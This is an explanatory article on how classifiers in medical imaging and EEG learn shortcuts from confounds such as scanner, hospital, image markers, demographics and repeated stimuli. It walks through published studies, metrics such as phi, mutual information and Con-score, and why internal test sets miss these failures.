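# Confounds in training data: how models exploit them, and whether known confounds can be corrected

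## What is a confound in training data, and when does it become a shortcut?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, sound recordings or brain scans into categories. Its developers collect examples, attach to each one the answer they want (the *label*, for instance "ill" or "healthy"), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's sorting rule until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The examples and their labels are the *training data*, and the adjusted program is the *model*. A *feature* is anything in the input that a model can use, from the brightness of a few pixels to the outline of a lung.

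A *confound* is a property of the data that correlates with the label in the training set but is not what the label describes. Many confounds are *recording conditions*, meaning anything about how a sample was captured, such as the device, site, lighting, session, operator or settings. Others are traits of the people in the sample, such as age or sex. Training favours any feature that helps the model match the labels, and a confound can help as much as a sign of disease can. If the model's answers come to depend on a confound, it has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works only while the confound still correlates with the label.

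The best-known case is a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues described in 2018. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts that the model, which worked on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token's position predicted the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the model did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

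### How a confound comes to go with the label

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, set out the causes for medical images. They split an image into two parts: X_Z, the structures that the disease produces, and X_A, the features that carry information about some other attribute, such as the patient's age or the hospital's equipment. With Y for the label, a dataset is free of bias when

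P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

The equation means that once the signs of disease are known, the rest of the image adds nothing to the prediction. It does not hold if the attribute has any causal effect on the disease, on how the disease looks, or on how annotators label it.

Sometimes the path runs through a common cause. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also changes how a brain looks on a scan, so signs of an older brain are correlated with the diagnosis. In other datasets the path comes from how people were selected. Jones and colleagues give the example of skin-lesion images from dermatology clinics. If racial groups differ in their access to a clinic, the share of malignant lesions in the dataset will differ by race, regardless of the share in the population. A research team that scans its patients at a clinic and its healthy volunteers at a university also creates a link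 between site and diagnosis, one with no biological cause. In each case both the illness and the confound leave traces in the input, and a model can use either.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field's terminology, distinguishes world-induced correlations from sampling-induced ones, with a classifier for water birds and land birds as its running example. Water birds appear against water more often in the world, so even an ideal sample would contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the water-bird pictures, the correlation is sampling-induced, because it comes from how the pictures happened to be collected.

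The same survey tries to clarify the terminology. In causal inference, a *confounder* is the common cause itself. In the bird example, this is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and what class it belongs to. Much of the machine learning literature uses the word for the background instead. In statistics, a *spurious correlation* is a correlation without causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from that meaning but then defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The terminology survey objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. *Clever Hans behaviour* describes what a model does with a confound, and is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but in fact relied on the faces of the people questioning it. Bell and Wang coded 65 papers in a first round of reading and found that very few used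 a causal definition. Researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held in new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition.

### Two scanners

Suppose a team has 1,000 scans, half of them from ill people, and two scanners.

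| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Scanner B | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A model that uses only the scanner, predicting "ill" for A and "healthy" for B, is right about 400 ill people and 400 healthy ones, so it reaches 80% accuracy without learning anything about the illness.

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how strongly a two-valued confound goes with a two-valued label. If a and b are the counts in the first row of the table, and c and d those in the second, then

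φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

In this example, φ = (160,000 − 10,000) / 250,000 = 0.6. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 or −1 means that the scanner perfectly predicts the label. When each scanner and each diagnosis accounts for half the sample, as here, the scanner-only rule has an accuracy of (1 + φ)/2.

At a different hospital that has only scanner A, the model classifies every patient as ill, so its accuracy is 50% if half of them are ill. At a hospital where the pattern is reversed, with most ill patients scanned on scanner B, φ is −0.6 and accuracy drops to 20%, well below chance.

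φ cannot reach 1 when the label and the confound split the sample in different proportions. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 people were ill, all 100 were scanned on scanner A, and each scanner still handled 500 people. φ would be only 0.33, even though everyone scanned on scanner B would be labeled healthy.

Developers normally check a model on an *internal test set*, held-out data from the same collection as the training data. A random test set of 200 of these scans would contain about 80 ill and 20 healthy people from scanner A, and about 20 ill and 80 healthy people from scanner B. The scanner-only rule would get about 160 of them right, which is 80% again. A model that recognised the illness itself with 80% accuracy would get the same overall score, so developers could not use that score to distinguish the two. A larger test set would only estimate the same misleading score more precisely.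 *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) makes the general point that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data or on validation data from the same distribution, would reflect the bias of the dataset. *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel) suggests that this may be why models score well in development and then fail in real settings.

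An *external test set*, with data collected elsewhere or in another way, helps only if the confound is related to the label differently there. Data from a second hospital that also sends its sickest patients to scanner A would have the same problem. Regrouping the scans by the confound does work, if someone recorded it. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) did this with British and American mammograms, forming one test subset that followed the country pattern (cancers from the country with more of them, non-cancers from the other) and one that reversed it. In the two-scanner example, a model using only the shortcut would score 100% on a subset that followed the pattern and 0% on one that reversed it.

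### A fault that overfitting does not explain

The usual worry about a model is *overfitting*, which means it has memorised quirks of its training examples and fails on new ones. An internal test set exists to catch this. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), whose account is the basis for the terminology survey's definition, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by sorting the decision rules that fit the training data. Rules that fail on new data from the same source are overfitting. Shortcuts work on that data, and so pass the internal test, but fail when the data change systematically. The remaining rules work in both cases.

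Their toy experiment shows how little the first two checks constrain a model. They trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position was no longer linked to class. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, though most people would say it was. They add that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a confound becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

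### Detectability and utility

A confound does harm only if a model can read it from the input and gains something by doing so. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, gave these conditions names. *Detectability* is how well the confound can be read from the input. *Utility* is how much knowing the confound helps to predict the label in the training data. They measure utility as mutual information,

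MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where A is the confound, Y the label, and H the uncertainty in bits. In the two-scanner example the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the scanner leaves 0.72, and the utility is about 0.28 bits.

Detectability is harder to measure. Training a second network to identify the scanner from the image can overstate it, because the illness also predicts the scanner. A network that recognised the illness perfectly but saw no trace of the scanner could answer "A" for every ill person and be right 80% of the time. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artefact". They left skin-lesion images unchanged but gave them made-up artefact labels that correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted the non-existent artefact well above chance, but the effect vanished when the researchers accounted for what the diagnosis already predicted.

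With real artefacts, utility and detectability both affected performance as expected. The team compressed 1,000 images heavily enough to cause visible damage, gradually strengthened the link between compression and malignancy, and tested on a set with the link reversed. Performance fell rapidly below chance as utility rose. Light compression, which the screening test could not detect, changed AUC by less than a thousandth of a point. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones reduced performance more.

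*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, for properties associated with malignancy. Both scores are adjusted for chance and can be used to rank properties within a dataset, but not to compare them between datasets.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
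| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Skin colour is fairly easy to detect here but doesn't help predict the label, while age helps somewhat but is hard to detect. The properties that score high on both measures are technical ones, probably because they stand in for the camera or the clinic, and they remained detectable even after every image was resized to the same dimensions. Even utilities this small can matter. When Drenkow and colleagues inserted a fully visible artificial mark with about the same utility and reversed its association with the label at test time, AUC dropped by about 0.2. That drop is a rough upper limit for the real properties, since none in the table is as visible as the mark.

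Jones and Glocker also tested the effect of detectability. In eleven combinations of dataset and personal trait, they relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy, then trained models on the result. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier could predict the group from the image only with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the trait became easier to predict. This fits the theory, but every combination above 0.9 used chest X-rays and none of those below did, so detectability and type of image changed together. The artefact experiments are clearer evidence because they used only one set of images.

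### Ordinary shift and valid proxies

Models also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to confounds. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these losses from those caused by confounds in detectors of synthetic speech. If recordings start to come through a telephone codec, both real and fake voices sound different, and almost any detector gets worse. This is ordinary *distribution shift*, and it does not mean that the model learned the wrong thing. In a widely used 2019 corpus, however, real and fake clips also differed in the stretches without speech. A detector that relied on those stretches would fail on a later corpus whose makers had trimmed them, even if it coped well with every codec. The contrast is clearer in the reversed hospital from the two-scanner example, where each scanner produces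 the same images as before and only the pairing of scanner and illness has changed.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) turns this into a definition by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Read strictly, this definition covers the hospital with one scanner but not the hospital where the scanner's association with the target is reversed, because the scanner still carries information there.

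A feature can also be useful for prediction without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, but the brightness does not cause the tides. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might still do reasonably well, because the link is stable wherever anyone would use the model. For a working model, the lack of a causal link therefore matters less than whether the association will hold when the model is used.

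### When age and sex belong in the prediction

Age and sex can be confounds in one study and not in another. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the image and is associated with the target differently in the sample than in the population where the model will be used. If women have higher clinical scores than men in the training sample but not in that population, sex is a confound. If the difference is the same in both, sex is not a confound, however strongly it affects the images.

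Jones and colleagues propose a similar test, which is to ask whether the causal path would still exist where the model will be used. Older people will be at greater risk of Alzheimer's disease in any clinic, so a model that predicts patients' outcomes should use age and would perform worse if forced to ignore it. An association between race and malignancy that arose from unequal access to clinics fails the test if the model is meant for people with equal access.

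Rao and colleagues' definition leaves out the claim that a researcher wants the accuracy to support. Age matters for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, but *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points to the separate question of whether a brain scan gives a doctor any information beyond the patient's age. For that question, age is a confound even in a sample that mirrors the population exactly, although the definition would not count it as one. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* predicted people's traits from their brain connectivity, and the correlation it reported for a measure of strength fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after adjustment for age and sex. The unadjusted figure may be enough for someone who only needs an estimate of strength, but only the adjusted figure can serve as evidence that brain connectivity reflects strength.

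We cannot tell from the training data alone whether a model's use of a feature is legitimate. Jones and colleagues built pairs of examples, one legitimate and one illegitimate, that nobody could distinguish using only observational data. Like a shortcut, a genuine sign of disease scores high on both utility and detectability, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the last step of their audit to someone with medical knowledge.

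## Which properties of recordings and people give the label away?

A model can use any systematic difference between the two classes' recordings as a shortcut. The same few sources of such differences recur in published cases, and the most familiar is the hospital where the recording was made.

### Hospital and scanner

The pneumonia detector that learned to use the metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient care network. It used the Indiana images only for external testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

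They give two reasons for the gap. First, Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Second, Mount Sinai used a looser standard for labels than the other two sites. A program read the radiologists' reports and marked an image as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Both differences helped make the hospital a predictor of the label.

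A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A convolutional network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score is higher than either single-hospital score because AUC measures how often an ill patient is ranked above a healthy one, and in roughly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the ill patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH. Knowing the hospital was enough to rank those pairs correctly.

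The network's AUC fell from 0.931 on internal test data to 0.815 in Indiana. Networks trained on only one of the two hospitals did no better there (0.725 and 0.756), so the drop does not prove that the confound ruined the model, though people often cite it as proof. The larger and more varied training set may even have helped. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so none of the Indiana figures is precise. Still, the comparison shows that the internal AUC was far too high an estimate of how well the network would do in Indiana.

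In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of the confound by varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
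| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores agreed. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, so the size of the external loss is uncertain, but the pattern is the same in both directions. Even in the most lopsided cohorts, the magnitude of φ was only about 0.22 because so few patients had pneumonia.

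Covering up the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also reveal the hospital. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images and for 95.6% of the Indiana ones. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression probably leave traces throughout the image.

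Collecting data at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

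The early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the same fault. Several teams took X-rays of infected people from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly (φ = 1). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt one such dataset. It combined 408 positive images from 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. A network trained on it did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost about half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

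They then trained on the Spanish data, which they had expected to be less confounded. It contained 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive images from hospitals in the same region, all published by one research team. The network again did much worse on the other dataset. The two Spanish collections covered different periods and different numbers of hospitals, and these differences were apparently enough for the network to tell them apart. They also tested other explanations, but the gap remained when they used simpler models and when they counted as positive only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

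To find out which cues the networks used, the team drew *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows left over from journal figures, and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image were multiplied by about a million. Moving the shoulders in another image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Changing randomly chosen patches of the same size had much less effect. These numbers come from individual images, so they don't measure how often the cues have such large effects.

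An external test would not have exposed one of these cues, the patients' position. It differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could still do well on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They inferred this from the drop in performance on external data and the cues that carried over to it, because they could not measure the share directly.

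Later work suggests that the properties that give the label away depend heavily on how a collection was put together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one kind of cue. Image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. This result is compatible with theirs, because positive and negative images can match in sharpness and contrast and still differ in markers or posture.

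A case from brain imaging closely resembles the two-scanner example. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners differ in the strength of their magnets, measured in tesla. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 model by Thibeau and colleagues that was meant to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease but learned to detect the magnet's strength. Most of the participants who developed the disease had been scanned at 3 tesla, and most of the controls at 1.5 tesla. The model classified everyone with a 3-tesla scan as at risk.

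### Background, framing and clinicians' marks

Outside medicine, scenery and lighting can also give the label away. A wildlife camera trap is an automatic camera that stays in one place, so all its pictures share a background. If a species appears mostly at one camera, or only at night, a classifier can learn to recognize the background or the darkness instead of the animal.

Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle of the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects networks that *segment* skin lesions, which means classifying each pixel as lesion or healthy skin. A convolutional network classifies each pixel from a window around it. Near the border, the window extends beyond the picture, and the software usually fills the missing part with zeros. The zeros therefore indicate that the pixel is near the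 border. Lesions are nearly always in the middle of the training images, so pixels near the border are nearly always healthy skin.

The network learned this shortcut. When Lin and colleagues cut pictures into quarters, so that lesions ended up off-centre, a network trained on the original pictures missed the parts of lesions near the border, while one trained on quartered pictures found lesions equally well everywhere. The first network could use the shortcut only because the zeros allowed it to detect the border.

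Clinicians also add marks to images. In fetal ultrasound, the operator freezes the image at the right view, then adds text and small measuring crosses called calipers. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline organs in 3,775 such images. When they digitally erased the marks from the test images, the network's outlines overlapped less with the correct ones. The overlap score, out of 100, fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head and from 93.8 to 91.8 for the femur. Scores for the abdomen and cervix fell by amounts between these two.

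Digital erasure might damage an image in other ways, so their second test is more convincing. They took 110 screen recordings of real examinations and followed the network's outline while the operator added marks to a frozen image. The outline changed even though the anatomy did not. The average overlap between the first and last outlines was between 82 and 95, depending on the organ, compared with 95 to 99 for a network trained on images without marks. This matters because an assistant that runs during a live scan has to work before the operator has placed any marks.

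Treatment can also reveal a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Lin and colleagues also list ink circles around suspicious moles, rulers beside them, and the blur that a tremor leaves on a Parkinson's patient's MRI scan. An external test may not expose cues like these, because doctors everywhere use chest tubes. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on the tube could perform well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who has no tube yet.

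### Several cues at once

It is often impossible to name a single confound. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* by training a small standard network on a task that should have been impossible: predicting from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. The Medical Independent (2025) quotes AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would give 0.5.

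The knee X-rays came from several sites. If eating habits differ between those places, any trace of the site helps to predict diet, even though beans presumably leave no mark on the knee. Age and sex probably help too, since a knee shows something of both and drinking habits vary with them. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the team removed variables such as the site or the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, the models found other patterns. The models could also predict the year of the X-ray.

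The study is therefore a useful warning against correcting one confound and declaring the data clean, but it does not identify which cues produced the two AUCs. Hill and colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn the year, for example, does not prove that it used the year to predict beer drinking. Saliency maps did not identify the cues either. The network also produced maps for its bean predictions, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes those maps as spurious.

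### Age, sex and race

Networks can detect many of a person's traits from a medical image, including some that doctors do not look for. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which models learned patients' race and sex from chest X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) reports that demographic traits can also be recovered from radiology *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a network converts images before classifying them. How well this works depends on the kind of image, and in Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiments it worked best on chest X-rays.

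A readable trait becomes a confound if it also goes with the label. Rane and colleagues tested this on brain scans of 12,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network had to distinguish chronic alcohol users from people who did not drink, and another had to predict how quickly people completed a trail-making test, a timed cognitive task. To measure how far each network's output depended on a trait, they defined a score,

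Con-score = R² × |cos θ|

R² measures how well a linear model can predict the trait from the network's last internal layer. θ is the angle between the direction in that layer that best predicts the trait and the direction the network uses for its own answer. The score is therefore high only if the network encodes the trait and its answers vary with the trait.

For alcohol use, sex had the highest Con-score of the eight variables, at 0.35, and most of the people whom the network classified as heavy drinkers were men. For the cognitive test, age scored highest, at 0.30, and the network tended to predict slower times for older people. The networks explained only 2.6% of the variation in alcohol use and 6.6% in the cognitive test, so the scans must have revealed little about drinking or mental speed beyond sex and age. A high Con-score shows that the trait and the prediction are aligned inside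 the network, but proving that the network relies on the trait would require changing the trait and seeing whether the prediction changes.

External testing is weak protection against demographic confounds such as sex, because the signs of sex on an X-ray, unlike side markers, don't differ from one hospital to the next. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray also performed well at new hospitals. If men test positive for COVID-19 more often than women at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a detector that partly relies on sex will do better than chance at both.

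### Recognising the person

When a dataset contains several recordings of each participant, a participant's identity can reveal the label. Suppose 20 people, 10 ill and 10 healthy, each provide 10 recordings, and the researchers put a random fifth of the 200 recordings in the test set. Nearly everyone will have recordings in both the training and test sets. A model that recognises each person by a personal quirk, and has learned whether that person is ill, will get almost every test recording right but do no better than chance on new people. This is *identity leakage*, and the usual way to prevent it is to split the data by person, so that all of someone's recordings are in the same set. Zech and colleagues did this with the Mount Sinai and NIH patients, as did DeGrave and colleagues with theirs.

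The way researchers split data into training and test sets can make a large difference to measured accuracy. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and a typical study cuts a few long recordings into many short segments. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, cite work by Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues on DEAP, a public dataset for recognising emotions. Accuracy on DEAP ranged from about 50% to about 90% depending only on how the researchers split the data. Models recognising individual people cannot account for the whole range, because a random split also puts neighbouring segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets.

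Identity matters most when each person has only one label, as with a diagnosis. In an emotion experiment, each participant goes through several emotions, so their identity doesn't reveal which one they are feeling. A recent survey that Xu and Plataniotis quote rules out the identity shortcut in emotion recognition for this reason. The remaining shortcuts in these experiments come from the recording block and from what the participants were shown.

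### Recognising the recording block

A hearing aid that could tell which of two voices its wearer is listening to could make that voice louder. Researchers train networks to do this from EEG. Shin, Choi and Lee (2026) examined one of these networks, NeuroHeed, in *Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction via Two-Stage Training*. In the dataset they used, 16 people each completed eight *trials* of about six minutes. In each trial, a person heard two Dutch speakers at once, one in each ear, and attended to the same speaker throughout.

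When the training and test segments came from different parts of the same trials, NeuroHeed picked out the correct voice almost 90% of the time. Its accuracy was below chance on trials absent from training. EEG signals drift slowly, for instance as the contact between electrode and skin changes, so segments from one trial resemble each other. A network can therefore identify the trial a test segment came from and choose the voice that was correct for that trial in training.

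Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They froze the part of the network that processes EEG and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify which trial each segment came from. The classifier was right for 55% to 76% of segments, depending on the trial, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Next they replaced each test segment of EEG with another from the same trial, recorded at least 30 seconds earlier or later. If the network had relied on the listener's attention to the words, this should have reduced its accuracy substantially, but accuracy only fell from 86.9% to 86.6%.

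In their last test, they trained the network from scratch on mismatched data, pairing the sound from each trial with EEG from a different trial, so that the EEG carried no information about what the listener was hearing. The network still reached 86.8% accuracy. The sound could not have revealed the answer, because each pair of voices occurred in two trials with the opposite speaker as the target. The network was using the EEG to identify the trial.

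### Recognising the picture or the video

Experimenters often show the same picture many times, because a single EEG response is very noisy. A widely used dataset from Stanford University contains responses from 10 people to 72 pictures in six categories, such as human faces and fruit. Each person saw every picture 72 times, for a total of 5,184 responses per person. If responses to one picture appear in both the training and the test data, a model can identify the picture from the response and assign its category without learning what pictures in that category have in common.

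Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, found this flaw in 18 of the 19 papers that had used the dataset to decode categories. The remaining paper did not describe its procedure in enough detail to judge. The researchers rebuilt eight models from these papers and tested each on new responses to pictures in its training data and on responses to pictures it had not been trained on. Accuracy was between 4.5 and 7.9 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar pictures. The best model fell from 51.3% to 43.3%, where chance is 16.7%, so most of its above-chance accuracy did not come from the confound.

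To test how much recognizing individual pictures could achieve alone, they made up 12 meaningless categories, each with one picture from every real category. The same model sorted responses to familiar pictures into these categories with 19.5% accuracy, compared with 8.3% by chance. With unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy was 8.5%. Kilgallen and colleagues observe that a researcher could use the flawed procedure to "confirm" any distinction, including ones that support claims of extrasensory perception.

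Models' scores were inflated by about a quarter of a point more for each extra point of accuracy on familiar pictures. They conclude that the progress reported since the first paper appears to vanish once the confound is gone, but their own results show that much of it remains. On unfamiliar pictures, the best later model still beat the original method by 8 points (43.3% to 35.4%), compared with 11 points on familiar ones.

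Kilgallen and colleagues trained and tested on the same people, so one might hope that testing on new people would be stricter. In emotion recognition, researchers do test on new people, and it does not help. The usual experiment shows participants film clips that are meant to make them feel happy, sad or afraid. In two popular datasets, SEED (15 people and 15 clips) and FACED (123 people and 28 clips), the emotion label belongs to the clip. Everyone who watches a given clip gets the same label, whatever they actually felt. Xu and Plataniotis write this as

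y = π(z)

where z is the clip, y is the emotion label, and π is the fixed list that assigns an emotion to each clip.

A network might learn to recognise from EEG which clip someone is watching. For example, it might pick up the response to a sudden cut or a loud noise, which occurs at the same moment in most viewers. When a new person watches that clip, the same response appears, so the network can recognise the clip and output the emotion assigned to it. Holding out people doesn't prevent this, because the clips and their labels stay the same, so the test must use new clips.

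| | Clips from the training data | New clips |
|---|---|---|
| **People from the training data** | Recognising the person or the clip can work | Recognising the person can work |
| **New people** | Recognising the clip can work | Neither can work |

Published results usually come from the lower left cell. Xu and Plataniotis compared it with the lower right one for three published methods, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. All three train a network to give similar outputs for different people watching the same clip. In a version of FACED with 24 clips and two labels, positive and negative, a simple classifier identified the clip from the networks' outputs 27% to 59% of the time, against a chance level of 4.2%. The training makes the outputs less dependent on the person, and it may also be why the clip is so easy to identify, though Xu and Plataniotis did not test this.

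The next table gives the accuracy of the three methods on that task, always with new people.

| Method | Familiar clips | New clips | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 17.9 points |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 5.4 points |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 26.1 points |

The last column is larger than the plain difference because it corrects for a bias towards new clips in the procedure. When Xu and Plataniotis scrambled the training labels, so that there was nothing to learn, all three methods still scored 3 to 6 points higher on new clips than on familiar ones. The methods choose their best training round using the test data, which inflates their scores more when the test set is small. The correction adds this advantage to the plain difference, assuming it is equally large with real labels. Even without the correction, each method did worse on new clips.

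Across all the tasks they tried, the corrected loss ranged from 2 to 44 points. On SEED it was about 12 points for both methods they could reproduce, which scored about 85% under the standard test. The 44-point loss came from DAEST on the nine-emotion version of FACED, where most emotions have only three clips, so a network has little chance to learn what an emotion such as fear looks like in general.

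A network could lose accuracy on new clips without having memorised anything. If it has learned real but narrow signs of fear, it may fail on a clip that frightens people in a different way. To address this, Xu and Plataniotis used meaningless categories like those of Kilgallen and colleagues. The networks could sort familiar clips into these categories even for new people, so they must have learned information about individual clips that has nothing to do with emotion. This supports memorisation as the main explanation, but it does not exclude a contribution from ordinary distribution shift. The measured loss could also understate the effect of memorisation, because the networks had seen every clip in an earlier stage of training and only the final classifier was new to the held-out ones.

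Earlier studies that compared ways of splitting EEG data could not have found this problem, because they used datasets in which the same clip can have different labels for different viewers. In DEAP, participants rate their own feelings, and in AMIGOS, another emotion dataset, outside raters assign the labels. Xu and Plataniotis recommend reporting results both on datasets like these and on datasets where a clip has the same label for every viewer. With self-reported labels, recognising the clip is not enough to determine the label, but it still helps to the extent that people agree about how the clip makes them feel.

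## Why does a network learn the confound, and how strong must the correlation be?

Training reduces a network's *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels, and the network can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is usually enough to tell animals apart in ordinary photographs, so training doesn't force a network to learn their shape as well.

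This explains why a network can learn a confound, but not why it would rely on one when the image also contains signs of the disease. How quickly the network learns each feature explains much of that reliance.

### Easy features come first

At each training step, the software calculates the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If one feature's values are ten times larger than another's, its weight gets ten times the gradient, and the same change in that weight moves the score ten times as far. The feature's influence on the score therefore grows 100 times as fast at the start of training.

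Something similar happens in neural networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use an approximation called the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), under which a very wide network behaves as if its output were linear in its weights. The network's error then splits into separate parts, one for each feature, and under a squared-error loss the share of each part that remains after training time t is

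e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ is a number (an eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the training data express the feature. If one feature's λ is ten times another's, 63% of the second feature's error is still there when only 1% of the first's is left.

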